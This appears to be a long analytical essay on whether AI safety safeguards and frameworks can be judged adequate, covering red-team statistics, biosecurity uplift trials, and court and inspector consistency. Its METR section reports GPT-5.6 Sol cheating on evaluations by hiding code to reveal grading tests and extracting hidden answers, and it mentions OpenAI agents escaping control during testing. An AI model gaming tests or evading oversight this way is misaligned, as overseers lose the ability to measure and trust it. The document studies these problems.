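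The number of incidents is also open to interpretation. Bonta's office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 are cases OpenAI reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Visiting a forbidden website and breaking into a government database might both count as a loss of control. Without a common definition, the gap between 27 and 80 could reflect concealment, different ways of counting, or both.

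Still, the larger number became public because an official with the power to demand answers asked OpenAI for them. Nobody is known to have done that in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state says OpenAI has otherwise supplied little beyond published material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

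No court has ruled on any of these allegations. If the state wins, a judge may have to spell out what OpenAI must do. An order to "test models safely" would leave the parties arguing over what "safely" means. If the judge instead specified how to isolate the test machines and who must watch them, the court would be writing a detailed safety rule for a single company. That rule could soon be outdated. Bonta cites a report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, so precautions that suit the present models may not suit the next ones. The parties could also settle, as companies and attorneys general often do, and OpenAI might then accept new safety requirements without a judge deciding whether the old safeguards were good enough.

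## Why can test results not settle whether a safeguard is adequate?

Even when skilled testers try to defeat a safeguard, their results won't settle whether it is adequate. Someone has to choose which threat to test, how hard to try to defeat the safeguard, how to score the results and how far they apply to real use, and then decide how much residual risk is acceptable. Careful people can disagree about any of these choices, even if the developer and its critics agree on what the company's framework promises, as OpenAI and the Midas Project did not.

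### What 300 failed attacks can show

If testers make 300 attempts to get dangerous help past a biological filter and all 300 fail, that is an excellent result, but it doesn't prove that the filter will always work. If each attempt independently has the same probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%, which statisticians call the 95% upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were any higher, testers would see 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time.

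A 1% success rate would mean about 100 successes in 10,000 real attempts. The true number may well be much lower, but the test can't rule out 100. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the testers would need roughly 30,000 failures in a row. A program can easily send 30,000 requests, but most will be variations on existing ideas.

Variations are a problem because the calculation treats every attempt as independent evidence. Suppose the testers had only ten ideas and tried each in 30 wordings. If the wording makes no difference, they have made only ten independent attempts, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

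Real attackers aren't independent either, since they learn from failures and share what works. Suppose nobody can beat the filter by ordinary means, but there is a 1% chance that someone finds a trick that works every time and posts it online straight away. The average is still about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, but the most likely number is zero, and if someone finds the trick, the number is close to 10,000. Testers who didn't think of the trick would report 300 failed attempts either way. The developer could handle occasional successes by banning individual accounts, but it would have to fix the filter within hours of a trick becoming public.

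Two assessors who accept the 1% bound can still disagree about whether the filter is adequate if their risk tolerances differ. One may call it adequate because most people who got through would be curious or joking. The other may think 100 openings are too many because one might be enough for somebody serious. Further tests could lower the bound, but they can't show how low it needs to be.

### Choosing an attacker and trying hard enough

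Testers must first decide whom they are worried about. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, distinguishes two chemical and biological (CB) thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. A quiz about published virology provides some evidence about CB-1, but little about whether a model can invent anything.

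Even for novices, experts disagree about which obstacle matters most. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity group SecureBio, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. They therefore find it falsely reassuring to assume, as people often do, that an amateur would be stopped by a lack of "tacit knowledge", the know-how that comes only from doing laboratory work. If they are right, a developer that mainly tests whether its model can teach difficult techniques could be reassured by results about techniques an attacker would not need.

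Developers often rely on red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which discusses an early version of Anthropic's framework, points out that red-teaming depends on the testers' expertise and creativity, which may not match a real adversary's. Testers also cannot try every input, and people may use a released model in ways the testers never considered.

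Testers also have to decide when to stop. In one test, Anthropic asked models to design RNA sequences using at most two hours of tool time and a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In another version, the models had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports of earlier attempts to learn from. Mythos 5 did better in this version on every measure except one. Testers who stopped after the first version would have underestimated it, and there is no obvious reason to think 24 hours was enough to find its limit.

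Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often repeated attempts. It treats this as a reason to discount impressive test results, since ordinary users won't get the same results. That seems right for a lone novice, but much less so for a well-resourced team, which could hire people with both kinds of expertise.

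More thorough testing also takes time and computing power. In 2025 the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice suggested that giving testers 20 business days could indicate that they had enough time for most risks. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* doubted that anyone could find the upper limit of every dangerous ability that quickly, and raised the concern that the effort would eventually halt training. It also asked what a developer should do with the results, such as whether to pause training if six out of 100 copies of a model succeed at a dangerous task, or if 60 do.

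Whether a safeguard is adequate depends partly on the attacker. Someone who gets one try is ten times as likely to succeed when the success rate is 60% as when it is 6%. But an attacker who can run 100 copies and tell which of them succeeded has a 99.8% chance of at least one success even at the lower rate, so the two results are almost equally bad when defending against that attacker.

### One model, three scores

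METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into a scoring problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

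Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that code revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
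|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (discards the attempts) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks measure reliably |

There is a case for each method. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but this may underestimate a model that could have done it without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming ability it may not have, although someone worried about hacking might see the theft itself as a sign of skill. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. That is why the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

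METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This seems a sensible way to reason when the main test has failed, but another assessor could accept the same data and give less weight to the trend or to OpenAI's scores.

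METR also had to interpret the cheating it saw. It found the amount of misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices and reports overt cheating would probably notice something worse. But it said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. An assessor therefore can't tell from a lower rate of detected cheating alone whether a model is safer or better at evading detection.

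A month earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report did not support it well enough. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had been limited to the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. A regulator who looked only at the two conclusions would have missed a substantial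 dispute about the evidence.

### From a test to a laboratory

On one multiple-choice virology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and human experts averaged 0.221. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether a score like that means a novice with a chatbot could make a virus. The trial used the models available in summer 2025.

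The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they worked with doesn't cause disease. The researchers told them only the goal of each task, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

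The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with the models cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters, or with multiplying them by more than two and a half.

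The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would finish. At the success rate they actually saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. So although the trial found no benefit, it did not rule one out.

Other results from the trial look less reassuring. The group with language models did better at growing cells, by 68.8% to 55.3%, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Assessors could accurately cite either the main result as grounds for calm or the pooled estimate as grounds for concern.

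In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND. It examined the DNA assembly task, in which each participant had to choose the right fragments and then join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right fragments, but only 12 of them made the right product, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work.

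Rodriguez and colleagues found from the participants' notebooks that many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. Much of the difficulty was in choosing the DNA, which a person can do entirely at a computer, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

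This makes the trial a poor basis for reassurance about current models, but it doesn't show how much they would help. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more able than the rest, in which case the others would have done worse than 41% even with the right fragments. Checking a model's advice also doesn't show how well a novice would follow it, which only a new trial could test.

Even a new trial would not reproduce the conditions of a real attack. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, while a real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and put the steps together. But an attacker could study every evening, whereas the participants could work on the problem only during the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

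A filter can also pass its tests without running on all of a developer's traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors rate the models' answers, between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. If testers had attacked the filter 30,000 times without success, they would still not have learned whether it ran on those conversations.

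### Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

Anthropic released the model underlying Mythos 5 to the public as Fable 5, with extra safeguards. It therefore had to decide whether the model could replace the rare experts in its CB-2 definition. It judged that the model could not, but acknowledged that this was a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

The strongest evidence on the other side came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the other three teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

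Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had nullified the specialists' advantage. It may have, but six teams are very few. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. All six teams also used the model, so the exercise can't show how far behind the generalists would have been without it.

On the other side, Anthropic cited reviewers' finding that the model was good at recombining published work but rarely produced anything they considered novel. Its judgement was also poor. It carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them, and reviewers repeatedly had to make it revise optimistic designs. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic added that AI models tend to do worse on real tasks than on well-defined tests, and that it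 could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work.

Yet in the same document Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also thought the model could materially increase an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon. These statements are consistent with its verdict only because Anthropic defines CB-2 by whether a model can take an expert's place. Making existing experts faster and more likely to succeed doesn't count, however large the effect.

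The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic narrowed the threshold to this one route. Whether the narrow definition is good depends on its purpose. Replacing scarce experts would increase the number of groups able to attempt an attack, which is reasonable to track. But someone who cares about the total probability of an attack should also care about a model that helps the few groups already capable of one. Anthropic could not determine from further tests of Mythos 5 whether its threshold ought to measure the number of capable groups or the total probability of an attack.

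Despite its verdict, Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters that redirect frontier biology research requests to an older model, and it planned to offer the full biological abilities only to vetted users. It still thought that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It concluded that the catastrophic risk from new weapons was low, "but higher than for any previous model", and didn't attach a number to "low". In September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards for the public release.

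### Acting without certainty

A developer that can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold can still act as though it has and apply the stronger safeguards. Developers already use this approach, called precautionary classification. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, but treated it as CB-1 anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company as "treating" all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

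Kasirzadeh proposed wider safety margins at higher levels of danger, so that a model would fall into a stricter category even when its estimated risk was below the usual threshold. At those levels, she also wanted the developer to bear the burden of proving that going ahead was safe.

This reply is largely right. Requiring safeguards until somebody proves safety removes the need to settle many questions that nobody can currently answer, and it would have spared OpenAI its argument over whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It also gives developers a financial reason to test well, because a developer with weak tests has to keep paying for safeguards that better tests might have shown to be unnecessary. If safeguards were required only after somebody proved danger, a developer could save money by testing poorly.

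Someone must still decide how much doubt is enough to treat a model as having crossed a threshold. In June, Anthropic was unsure about both thresholds. It applied the CB-1 classification by default because it had no compelling evidence against doing so. It thought the model was close to the CB-2 threshold but classified it as below. These decisions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the evidence on CB-2 was more mixed, but a more cautious company could have classified the model as above CB-2 from the same evidence, which came from six teams and reviewers' comments.

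The size of a safety margin is a choice too. A regulator might tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack gets past a filter, and add a tenfold margin because testers are less inventive than real attackers. Developers would then need to show an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 independent attacks, all of which fail. But no test produced the 1 in 1,000 figure, and the factor of ten is at best an informed guess about how much testers miss.

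Larger margins also have a downside, because stricter filters turn away more legitimate researchers. Inference Magazine argues that vaguely worded precautionary rules have led Britain to regulate radiation a hundred times too strictly, and warns that something similar could happen with AI. The figure is contestable, but the worry is fair, because an instruction to "be careful" sets no limit on how strict an official should be.

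Classification also does not settle whether the stronger safeguards work well enough. By treating GPT-5.6 as High, OpenAI accepted that the model needed them, and it says the safeguards it built "sufficiently minimize" the risks. An assessor can agree with the classification and still think the safeguards do not reduce the risks enough.

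## How consistently do courts and inspectors in other fields judge safety practices?

Judges and inspectors in other fields have spent decades deciding whether safety precautions are good enough, and they still disagree a great deal. Nuclear inspectors vary widely in how many violations they catch, and food inspectors standing in the same kitchen score it differently. A federal court has thrown out a penalty that two rounds of administrative appeal had upheld. Researchers have tested some remedies for this inconsistency, and a few work, though the best evidence comes from fields with hundreds or thousands of similar sites.

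### Three appeals about computer security

American computer security law relies heavily on words like "reasonable" and "appropriate", much as newer AI laws do. Three federal appeals show how judges handle those words when a company challenges enforcement.

#### LabMD

LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had a policy against unauthorised software, but in about 2005 somebody, probably the billing manager, installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on her computer. The program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A data-security firm found the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, after LabMD refused, arranged for the file to reach the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices "unfair" business practices.

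The FTC alleged that LabMD's security was unreasonable as a whole, rather than complaining only about LimeWire. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC hadn't proved that consumers had suffered, or were likely to suffer, substantial injury. The FTC's commissioners reversed his decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The order was to last at least twenty years.

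The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order in 2018. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, Tjoflat (2018) assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security had been unlawful, but objected that the order required the company to meet a standard without specifying how.

He imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce the order. The FTC tells a judge that LabMD's programme isn't reasonably designed because it lacks some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The order never mentions x, so the judge has no basis for preferring either expert, and the FTC can't prove a violation by the required clear and convincing evidence. If the judge ordered LabMD to adopt x anyway, the judge would be rewriting the order at a hearing meant only to enforce it. The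 FTC might then return to demand y, and later z, until the court was effectively managing the company.

The size of the possible penalties made this worse. A company that broke the order faced a penalty of up to $41,484 per violation, or per day if the violation continued. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost about $15 million. Tjoflat thought a company facing such penalties was entitled to know beforehand what would trigger them.

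I find this convincing about orders, but less so as a general claim that courts can't judge reasonableness. Judges and juries often choose between equally qualified experts, for example when a patient sues a surgeon. In those cases the plaintiff usually only has to show that negligence is more likely than not, and the defendant isn't being punished for disobeying a court. Tjoflat suggested that an order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce, but it wouldn't have required LabMD to improve the rest of its security, however bad it was.

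The order also required an independent professional to certify every two years that the programme worked with "sufficient effectiveness", a requirement the opinion doesn't analyse. The judge could defer to the certificate, but if a second professional with the same qualifications would have refused to sign it, the judge would still have to decide whether the programme was good enough.

Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) points out that most of the FTC's existing data security settlements had similar wording, so the ruling cast doubt on them too. The ruling doesn't bind the California courts that will hear the state's suit against OpenAI, but a judge there who ordered the company to maintain "adequate safeguards" could face the same repeated disputes over whether the order requires x, y or z.

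#### M.D. Anderson

The M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, part of the University of Texas, lost control of patients' data in 2012 and 2013, when a thief stole an unencrypted laptop and staff lost two unencrypted USB drives. Midpage's *MD Anderson v. HHS* puts the number of patients at about 34,000. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fined the hospital $4,348,000.

One of the rules behind the fine required the hospital to "implement a mechanism" to encrypt such data. M.D. Anderson had made employees sign agreements to encrypt patients' data, trained them and given them the means to do it. In 2021 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, held that this was a mechanism. According to WilmerHale's *Fifth Circuit Issues Landmark HIPAA Decision That Will Impact Future OCR Investigations* (2021), the court did not read the rule as requiring "bulletproof protection". Three unencrypted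 devices showed that some staff had ignored the mechanism, or that the hospital had enforced it badly, but not that it was missing.

The rule required encryption to exist, but HHS tried to punish a failure in how it operated. The case hardly concerned adequacy. The rule did contain an open standard, because a hospital had to encrypt only where that was "reasonable and appropriate", according to an account of the case on Mondaq. But that standard governed whether a hospital had to have encryption and set no minimum for how well the encryption had to work.

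A safety framework could have the same gap. A developer might promise "a filter against biological misuse" and then leave the filter off for one group of users, as Anthropic did with its contractors' 133 million exchanges. The developer could cite M.D. Anderson and argue that it had a filter. A court might not accept this, since the hospital's staff had disobeyed an encryption policy, while the developer would have had no filter at all on that traffic. SB 53 also requires a developer to comply with its framework as well as write one. Still, the safest promise for a company is that a safeguard exists, and careful readers should notice when a company has promised only that.

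Justia's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center* (2021) lists four independent grounds for vacating the fine, and the encryption rule was only one of them. The department had also misread a disclosure rule and the legal limits on penalties, and by the time of the appeal it had conceded that it couldn't defend a fine above $450,000.

The remaining ground was inconsistency. M.D. Anderson pointed out that another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, had lost unencrypted data and paid no penalty. HHS replied that every case depends on its facts, but the court held that an agency must treat like cases alike or explain why it hasn't. OpenAI's spokesman made a similar complaint, that California had singled the company out. The federal ruling doesn't bind a state attorney general, though, and deciding which cases are alike also takes judgement. If two developers lose control of their agents, but one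 had better monitoring and the other had the more dangerous model, it isn't obvious that they deserve the same treatment.

#### Wyndham

An open standard did better in a case against the hotel company Wyndham. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud losses, according to the FTC. When the FTC sued, Wyndham argued that it had lacked fair notice because nobody had told it which security measures the law required.

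In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit rejected this defence. It held that a civil law on business conduct gives too little notice only if it is so vague that it amounts to no standard at all. The FTC Act does set a standard, which is whether a practice causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. For security, this means comparing the probability and size of the harm with the cost of better protection. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but said a company was not entitled to "such precision as would eliminate all close calls". It was enough that Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court could rule against it.

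Wyndham's case was far from borderline. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewalls at all at critical points, no encryption on some customer files, and at least one hotel system, made by Micros, that used "micros" as both user name and password. The court thought that after the second attack, the danger of losing a lawsuit should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham. The FTC had also published a guide in 2007 that recommended several of the missing measures, and had brought an earlier complaint against another company with very similar allegations.

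So the standard survived, but in a case that was mostly about whether security measures existed at all. The court had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, and it expressly left open whether Wyndham's security had been unfair. The company settled that December, so no court ever decided that question. It would be much harder to win a case against a developer that had some sort of biological filter and a respectable expert to defend it than against a hotel chain with no firewall.

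Wyndham and LabMD are compatible because a legislature writing a statute can be vaguer than a judge writing an order. The question in Wyndham was whether a statute could require every company to be reasonable and leave courts to identify the clear failures. LabMD concerned an order that placed the same general requirement on one company, with daily penalties for violations.

Agencies are somewhere in between. The Third Circuit noted that courts require clearer notice when they defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation, and that Wyndham had lost this protection by insisting that no such interpretation existed. If New York's new AI office issued a rule requiring "adequate" filters and punished a developer under its own interpretation of the word, the developer might reasonably ask for clearer notice than Wyndham got.

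None of this shows how consistent courts are in general. Most of the FTC's security cases had ended in settlements, and the few that reach an appeal are probably those in which both sides thought they could win. The officials in LabMD disagreed at every stage, but a handful of hard cases can't show how often officials disagree about ordinary ones. Measuring that requires many assessors to judge the same thing.

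### Putting a number on agreement

Inter-rater agreement, the rate at which independent assessors reach the same verdict, is easy to calculate but often misleading, because assessors who each give one verdict in nearly every case will agree much of the time by chance.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each assessor assigned passes and fails at random in their own usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

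Suppose two assessors each examine the same 100 filters and each passes 90. They agree on passing 84 and failing 4, and disagree on the other 12, so their observed agreement is 0.88. By chance, they would both pass a filter with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, which means the assessors achieved a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agreed on only 4 of the 16 filters that at least one of them failed.

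If each assessor had instead passed half the filters and they had still agreed on 88, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.76. So the same 88% can be good or rather poor agreement, and kappa values from groups with very different pass rates aren't really comparable. People often use a scale on which anything above 0.6 is "substantial", but Landis and Koch, the statisticians who proposed it, admitted in 1977 that the divisions were arbitrary.

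Even a perfect kappa doesn't make the verdicts right, since both assessors may share a mistaken belief about how attackers behave.

### Inspectors looking at the same kitchen

Inspectors in several fields judge inconsistently even where safety matters a lot. Ho's *Does peer review work?* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2017) cites a study of forty nuclear inspectors who detected between under 10% and over 60% of violations. American nursing-home inspectors enforced more than a thousand regulations by one count, including one about maintaining "each resident's dignity". A study of their low reliability found that they forgot some of the standards.

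New York's restaurant inspectors provide clearer evidence. The city assigned them to restaurants at random, so each inspector should have seen roughly the same mix of good and bad kitchens. At the time of a 2009 audit, a restaurant failed if it reached 28 violation points. Some inspectors gave an average of 15 points and others 50, so a typical restaurant might pass or fail depending on its inspector. A separate study of more than 120,000 New York inspections found that a restaurant's score on one routine visit barely predicted its score on the next.

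Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, tried to address this with Becky Elias, who worked in the food programme of King County, the area around Seattle. The programme is responsible for about 11,000 establishments, according to their paper *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*. In 2014 they began a randomised trial of peer review among the county's food inspectors.

The county randomly assigned half of its inspection staff to the new system. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague. They took turns leading inspections, and both scored the violations independently. The programme then used the differences in their scores to identify which parts of the health code caused the most confusion, and trained the staff on those. The other inspectors carried on as before.

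The two inspectors in each pair saw identical conditions but disagreed about 60% of the time. How serious that is depends on whether the figure counts visits or individual items. If a form had 45 items and two inspectors agreed on 98% of them, they would still differ on at least one item in about 60% of visits (1 − 0.98^45). Disagreement on 60% of individual items would be far worse. Anyone who reports agreement between assessors of AI developers should state whether the unit is the company, the safeguard or the checklist item.

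Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups had carried out alone. Peer review raised the number of violations that inspectors detected and scored by 17% to 19%. Elias and Ho, quoted in Stanford Lawyer, explained that the increase came mainly from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite anything. As a result, the staff as a whole became more consistent.

This is good evidence that colleagues can make each other's judgments more consistent. Ho was rightly more tentative about the gain in consistency than about the rise in citations, because consistency is measured across inspectors, and a single health department doesn't employ very many, even if they carry out many inspections. The stricter scores also weren't necessarily more accurate. The lenient inspectors may have learned to see violations they used to miss, which seems likely when a colleague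 is pointing them out, or they may have learned that their colleagues disapproved of leniency.

Inspectors worked in pairs one day in five, which is a lot of an inspector's week, but they still inspected restaurants on those days. The county didn't need a new law or a longer health code.

### Auditors who wrote down the wrong number

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the customer.

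Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They randomly placed 233 of 473 factories under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old system. The researchers assigned an auditor to each of the 233 factories at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the factories did not control the payment. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories, and in the second year the auditors also earned more if their readings had been accurate.

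Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (essentially soot and dust), but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by faulty equipment or poor training.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period reported more honestly under the new one, so they evidently already knew how to take accurate readings. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters.

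The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't show which of them mattered most. The re-checks might have been enough without the central fund, or the other way round. A government that copied only the cheapest part couldn't know from this experiment whether that part would work alone.

### Honest disagreement and bias

King County's inspectors disagreed honestly, as far as anyone can tell. They read the code differently, noticed different things or disagreed about what was worth writing down. Gujarat's auditors were biased, and their errors tended to favour the people who paid them. Honest disagreement and bias both make an assessment unreliable, but a remedy for one can be useless against the other.

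Using more assessors reduces error when they disagree honestly. Suppose three assessors each reach the wrong verdict 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority will be wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, which is half the rate for one assessor. If all three depend on the same company for their fees and lean the same way, a vote may not reduce error at all. Peer review, in which inspectors pair up to learn from each other, has the same weakness. It would not have helped at New York's restaurant inspectorate, which had about seventy people in the late 1980s. In 1988 and 1989, 46 of its current and former staff pleaded guilty to extortion or were convicted at trial.

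Agreement statistics don't show very well whether auditors are accurate. If two Gujarati auditors had each passed 93% of factories at random, they would have agreed 87% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have been about zero. But if both had passed every factory whose owner was a good customer, kappa could have been high. Because the re-checks compared the auditors' readings with actual chimney emissions, they exposed false readings that comparing the auditors with each other could have missed.

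*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when a member of the audit team had audited the same factory before. They also reported fewer when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

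The result about payment looks like the bias in Gujarat. Inexperienced auditors probably miss things because they lack skill. A returning auditor may have grown too friendly with the managers, or may have stopped checking places that were fine last time. The result for all-male teams is harder to classify. Perhaps workers tell women about different problems, but the audit records can't show what workers didn't tell the auditors.

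These auditors were not assigned at random, so the evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment. Factories that pay for their own audits might be better run, and factories on a second visit might have fixed what the auditor found on the first. The researchers adjusted for many differences between factories, but there could be others they couldn't observe. I would still take the finding about who pays seriously, because it matches the Gujarat result.

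Assessors can also be lenient in good faith. King County's reluctant inspectors weren't taking bribes, and an AI auditor who tends to pass safeguards may sincerely think that critics exaggerate the danger. One way to test whether incentives explain the leniency is to change who chooses and pays the auditor, and see whether the verdicts change. If they don't, the remedy is more likely to be training, clearer guidance or a second opinion.

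### From thousands of restaurants to a few developers

King County could learn from its disagreements because it had thousands of kitchens with similar fridges, sinks and cutting boards. An inspector who learned how to judge the spacing between raw chicken and salad in one kitchen could use the lesson in the next. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they build their safeguards differently, so what an assessor learns about one developer's filter may not apply to a competitor that relies on training the model to refuse.

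Consistency is also hard to measure when there are few developers to assess. If two teams assessed five developers and agreed about four of them, the agreement rate would be 80%, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to over 99%. The teams could instead compare their judgments of many safeguards at each company. This would give them more data, but less than the number of safeguards suggests, because a team that trusts a developer's management will tend to trust all of its safeguards.

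Nuclear power is a closer comparison than restaurants. The American regulator had about eight hundred inspection staff for some one hundred civilian reactors and thirty research reactors, so it could study each site in depth. The forty inspectors still varied widely, so having few sites and plenty of staff evidently doesn't produce consistency by itself.

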